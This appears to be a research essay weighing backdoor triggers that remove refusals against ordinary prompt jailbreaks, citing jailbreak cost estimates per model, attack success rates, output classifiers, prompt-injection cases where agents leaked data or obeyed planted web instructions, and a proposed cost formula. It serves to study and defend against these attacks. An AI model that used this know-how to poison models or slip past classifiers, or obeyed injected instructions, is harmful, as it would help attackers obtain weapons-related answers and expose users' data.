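The argument that a triggered jailbreak is a greater concern than a prompt jailbreak depends on prompt jailbreaks taking a lot of effort to find. In 2026, that is true of some leading models but not others.

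FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into components and wrote software that recombined them into new jailbreaks. It then sent several hundred thousand prompts to four leading models, asking for help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber attacks. It called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one of these areas, which is a practical standard but looser than requiring success on every harmful request.

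By July 2026, FAR.AI had found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its software would probably cost more than $14,000. An attack on Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. Finding an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every area tested cost $58, and finding one that worked for cyber attacks alone cost $24. Some of the successful attacks used material that can be found online in about fifteen minutes.

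These prices are for an attacker who puts in little effort. For some models, expert help increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. FAR.AI also held back some attacks, so the failure to break two models does not show that they are secure. $14,000 is a small sum to a government or a criminal group. Bribing an employee to poison a model could easily cost more, and it also carries a risk of exposure.

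Other tests measure how often a single attempt succeeds. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives these rates for models released in November 2026:

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

A persistent attacker could succeed even at the lowest rate. If attempts were independent, 50 attempts with a 1.4% chance each would give about even odds of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, because some requests are harder than others and a person can learn from failures. Each success yields only one harmful answer, whereas a universal trigger is supposed to keep working.

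Participants' results varied widely in Gray Swan's public contest that month. About 4,500 people made 5.7 million attempts on a group of anonymous models, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, succeeded at least once. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for the most resistant model to 11.4% for the least resistant. A working trigger would therefore have given most participants an advantage.

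A backdoor trigger would have been almost worthless to attackers on some models. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that attackers with little skill bypassed the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro 98–100% of the time in every area tested. A public jailbreak for the previous version still worked unchanged. A trigger could not have raised those rates by more than two percentage points.

### Safeguards outside the model

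Refusal removal disables only one kind of safeguard. Many companies also run separate classifiers trained to recognize harmful text. An input classifier checks the request before the main model answers, and an output classifier checks the answer before the user sees it. FAR.AI also lists monitors that read the model's reasoning. If a trigger makes the main model comply, an output classifier may still block the harmful answer.

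Output filters make many of the success rates for backdoors hard to apply to hosted models. For example, Mahmoud and colleagues counted refusal removal as successful when the classifier Llama Guard 3 judged an answer unsafe. A company that ran the same classifier on its model's output would have blocked exactly those answers, so the attacker would have received none of them even though the model was badly compromised.

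The trigger's holder would have to get past such a classifier by finding a request whose answer it failed to recognize. This is much like searching for a prompt jailbreak, which the trigger was supposed to make unnecessary. Forethought allows for this by including a way to trick any classifiers in its definition of refusal removal. The attacker still has an advantage, because they only have to defeat the classifiers.

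FAR.AI's prices, by contrast, are for getting past a company's safeguards as a whole. Comparing the $14,000 estimate with a laboratory backdoor's 95% success rate does not show that the backdoor is better, because the two figures measure different tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduces a model safety index, distinguishes refusals by the model from refusals by the API, the service through which software reaches the model. Tests of backdoors would benefit from the same distinction.

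Classifiers vary in quality and coverage. *xAI's Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails*, a forum post from July 2025, says that xAI added simple keyword-based classifiers a few days after the author's tests. They blocked some chemical, biological and self-harm queries but stopped none of the methods in the post. A trigger might still help an attacker cause harms that a company's classifiers do not cover. Insiders can also poison the classifiers themselves, as Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) demonstrate in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*.

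### Who gains in four settings

A trigger adds almost nothing except convenience for an attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own computer. The attacker controls the whole system, including whether any classifiers run. They can remove the refusals themselves or download a version from which someone else has removed them. They may not need to do either with a model like the original Mistral-7B, which already complied with most harmful requests.

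When another company downloads a backdoored model and deploys it, for example as a customer service chatbot, however, the attacker can reach the model only through the company's website and cannot change the weights. The trigger benefits whoever planted it and anyone they told about it. The company bears the blame for harmful answers and may not know that the model was tampered with.

Yet it isn't obvious what the attacker wants from that chatbot. If the model is public, the attacker can download another copy and remove its refusals. The trigger is useful only if the deployed copy offers something more, such as access to private records, the ability to take actions, or free computing power. Embarrassing the company might be another motive. Most research on uploaded backdoors assumes this setting, but experiments that only count harmful answers do not measure these extra gains.

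A trigger could help an attacker most on a hosted frontier model. Outsiders cannot get the weights, the model may know more than any open-weight model, and a prompt jailbreak can take a lot of effort to find. An employee, contractor or annotator who planted a working trigger would gain a capability that few others had, and could sell it.

A backdoor is also hardest to plant in this setting. The developer controls the last stages of training and can add more safety training after the poisoned data. An outsider who puts text on the web has little control over what happens next, and the one attempt to plant refusal removal through pretraining data failed. The developer can also run classifiers on every conversation and search its logs for suspicious strings. Insiders face fewer of these obstacles, so they are a more plausible threat here than outsiders.

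The last setting is an agent that reads untrusted text, such as an assistant that summarizes email or browses the web. Here the attacker does not have to be the user. A stranger could benefit by putting the trigger and a harmful instruction in a web page that the user's agent reads, and the user may be the one harmed.

Attackers can make an agent follow their instructions without poisoning the model. *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted*, a news story about one such attack, explains that language models cannot reliably distinguish a user's instructions from text in an email sent by someone else. Attackers exploit this by hiding instructions in the email, a technique called prompt injection. Models have not learned to refuse many of these instructions, such as forwarding a message, so removing refusals would not make those attacks more effective.

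A trigger could matter when the agent follows ordinary injected instructions but refuses openly harmful ones. Guo and colleagues found some evidence that refusal removal extends to agents. On their tests of agent tasks and dangerous code, the backdoored models succeeded 2.83 times as often as before. But they measured whether the models would do harmful things, and did not hide the trigger in a document the agent read while working for someone else. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) studies backdoored agents that send out private data through their tools. Leaking data is closer to what a stranger might want, but it is a different target behavior from refusal removal.

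### When a backdoored model meets a prompt jailbreak

Planting a backdoor can also make a model more vulnerable to regular jailbreaks. Hughes and colleagues report that the backdoored models in their 2026 suite were significantly more susceptible to them. This would help people who don't know the trigger, so an attacker who wanted exclusive access would lose some of that exclusivity.

It would also warn developers, who test their models against known jailbreaks and might investigate or hold back the release after a sudden loss of resistance. Hughes and colleagues argue that the only backdoors worth defending against are ones that would pass a regular audit, and they doubt that any model poisoned by such crude methods would reach production. Their suite is therefore better evidence about the side effects of crude fine-tuning than about what a careful insider could achieve.

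Guo and colleagues tested whether their trigger and known jailbreaks work better together. They used three automated jailbreaks, PAIR, TAP and PAP, which use language models to rewrite a harmful request until another model accepts it. The table shows averages over three collections of harmful requests for Qwen2.5-7B. The harmfulness score comes from StrongREJECT, which accounts for how useful an answer is.

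| Request | ASR, unpoisoned, no trigger | ASR, poisoned, with trigger | Harmfulness, unpoisoned, no trigger | Harmfulness, poisoned, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 14.0% | 65.2% | 14.4 | 37.5 |
| PAIR | 56.0% | 82.5% | 44.0 | 58.8 |
| TAP | 60.0% | 82.9% | 46.5 | 59.1 |
| PAP | 74.1% | 86.0% | 56.5 | 64.7 |

The combination beat either attack alone on every measure, so an attacker can gain by using both. The results don't establish Guo and colleagues' claim that the trigger enhances the other methods, because two attacks that worked independently would also do better together. If the trigger succeeded on 65.2% of requests and PAIR independently succeeded on 56.0%, at least one of them would succeed on about 85%. The measured rate for the combination was 82.5%. The same calculation gives 86% for TAP and 91% for PAP, also slightly above the measured rates.

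The table also shows that, with plain requests, the trigger achieved a higher success rate on the poisoned model than PAIR or TAP did on the unpoisoned one, but a lower rate than PAP. All three prompt jailbreaks scored higher than the trigger on harmfulness, so someone who wanted useful answers from Qwen2.5-7B would have done better with a published jailbreak than with this backdoor.

This is the closest to a fair comparison so far, and it supports the view that triggers are the lesser concern. But it covers only one small open model, which ordinary jailbreaks defeat easily, and its trigger is a long set of instructions rather than a short secret word. It also includes no outside classifiers and does not account for the attacker's effort or expense. Guo and colleagues did not report how the prompt jailbreaks performed on the poisoned model without the trigger, so some of the combined effect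 could come from a general weakening of the model, as in Hughes and colleagues' suite.

### Claims about deployed systems

None of the publicly reported cases described here is a confirmed example of someone secretly planting refusal removal in a deployed model. The most suggestive is the DeepSeek R1 case that Banerjee and Aarne describe. To confirm that Pliny the Liberator's text caused the bypass, someone would need to compare R1 with a version trained without that text, because the same prompt might have worked on that version too.

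In a similar case, according to The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*, Pliny got Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max to produce obscene lyrics with a prompt of only 11 words. Some observers blamed poisoned training data, but Pliny said the model's search tool had retrieved instructions that Pliny had put on the internet months before. If so, this was a prompt injection rather than a backdoor, because the model read the instructions during the conversation and did not have to learn anything from them in training.

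The two explanations can look the same from the outside, because in both a few words trigger behavior that depends on text someone planted online. Turning off the search tool would help distinguish them. If the words still worked, training would become a more likely explanation, though an ordinary prompt jailbreak would still be possible.

In 2025 people also claimed online that Grok would drop its guardrails when a user typed the name of a well-known jailbreaker. They suggested that the model had learned the association from jailbreaks posted on the web. This is speculation. Even if the name worked, the model could have learned the association without anyone planting it, and Grok's refusals were weak in any case. SecurityWeek's *Grok-4 Falls to a Jailbreak Two Days After Its Release* (2025) describes how a combination of two known techniques broke the model through conversation, without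 any special word. The forum post on Grok 4 also reports that ordinary prompting defeated its safeguards.

When a model abandons its refusals so easily, almost any word may appear to be a trigger. A better test would use requests that Grok normally refused and compare the jailbreaker's name with other names and with no name. If only that name worked, that would be good evidence of a learned trigger. Evidence that someone had planted it would have to come from the training data or from the person responsible.

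### The missing experiment

None of the studies described here tests a trigger and prompt jailbreaks against the same complete set of safeguards and measures what each requires of the attacker. Such an experiment could start from a design in *BadEngram* (2026), which attacks a memory component of language models. It tests a clean and a backdoored model, each with and without the trigger. On 100 ordinary factual questions, accuracy was between 84% and 90% in all four conditions, so neither the backdoor nor the trigger changed accuracy much.

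Each of the four conditions should be tested on harmful requests with and without the best available prompt jailbreak, making eight combinations. Guo and colleagues' comparison covers five of these. The most important omission is the backdoored model with a prompt jailbreak but no trigger, which would show how much the poisoning helps people who do not know the trigger.

The comparison should use the same requests and judge throughout, and include usefulness scores and unfamiliar topics, as a fair benchmark table should. Researchers should then repeat it with input and output classifiers switched on, using a model that resists prompt jailbreaks well. If prompts already break the model easily, there is little room for a trigger to do better.

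Counting costs is harder, but a simple measure would be the attacker's average cost per useful answer:

$$C=\frac{F/q+na}{ns}$$

Here $F$ is the cost of one attempt to plant a trigger or find a jailbreak, and $q$ is the chance that it works. The attacker then sends $n$ requests at a cost of $a$ each, and a share $s$ of them get past all the safeguards and return a useful answer.

If planting a trigger costs $50,000 and the trigger has a one in five chance of surviving later training, the expected cost per surviving trigger is $250,000. If that trigger works on 90% of 1,000 requests, and sending them costs almost nothing, each useful answer costs about $278. If a prompt jailbreak costs $14,000 to find and works on 75% of the same requests, each useful answer costs about $19. These figures are invented, apart from the $14,000, which is taken from FAR.AI's lower estimate.

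The prompt jailbreak becomes more expensive if the company keeps fixing it. If the attacker had to find a new one after every 50 requests, they would need 20 searches for the same 1,000 requests, and the cost would rise to about $373 per useful answer. The trigger would then be cheaper, as long as nobody discovered it. An experiment should therefore run long enough to include the defenders' responses, and should record how many failed requests each attacker sends, because those requests might expose the attacker.

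The results would also need a common severity scale. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports on a rating system proposed by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. A universal trigger would probably rate high for scope and ease of use, because it is meant to work on many requests and takes no skill to type. Its capability rating would depend on the model and what the classifiers let through. The difficulty of planting it would need a separate score. Without one, a trigger that only a senior employee could install would look as dangerous as a jailbreak that anyone can copy from a website.
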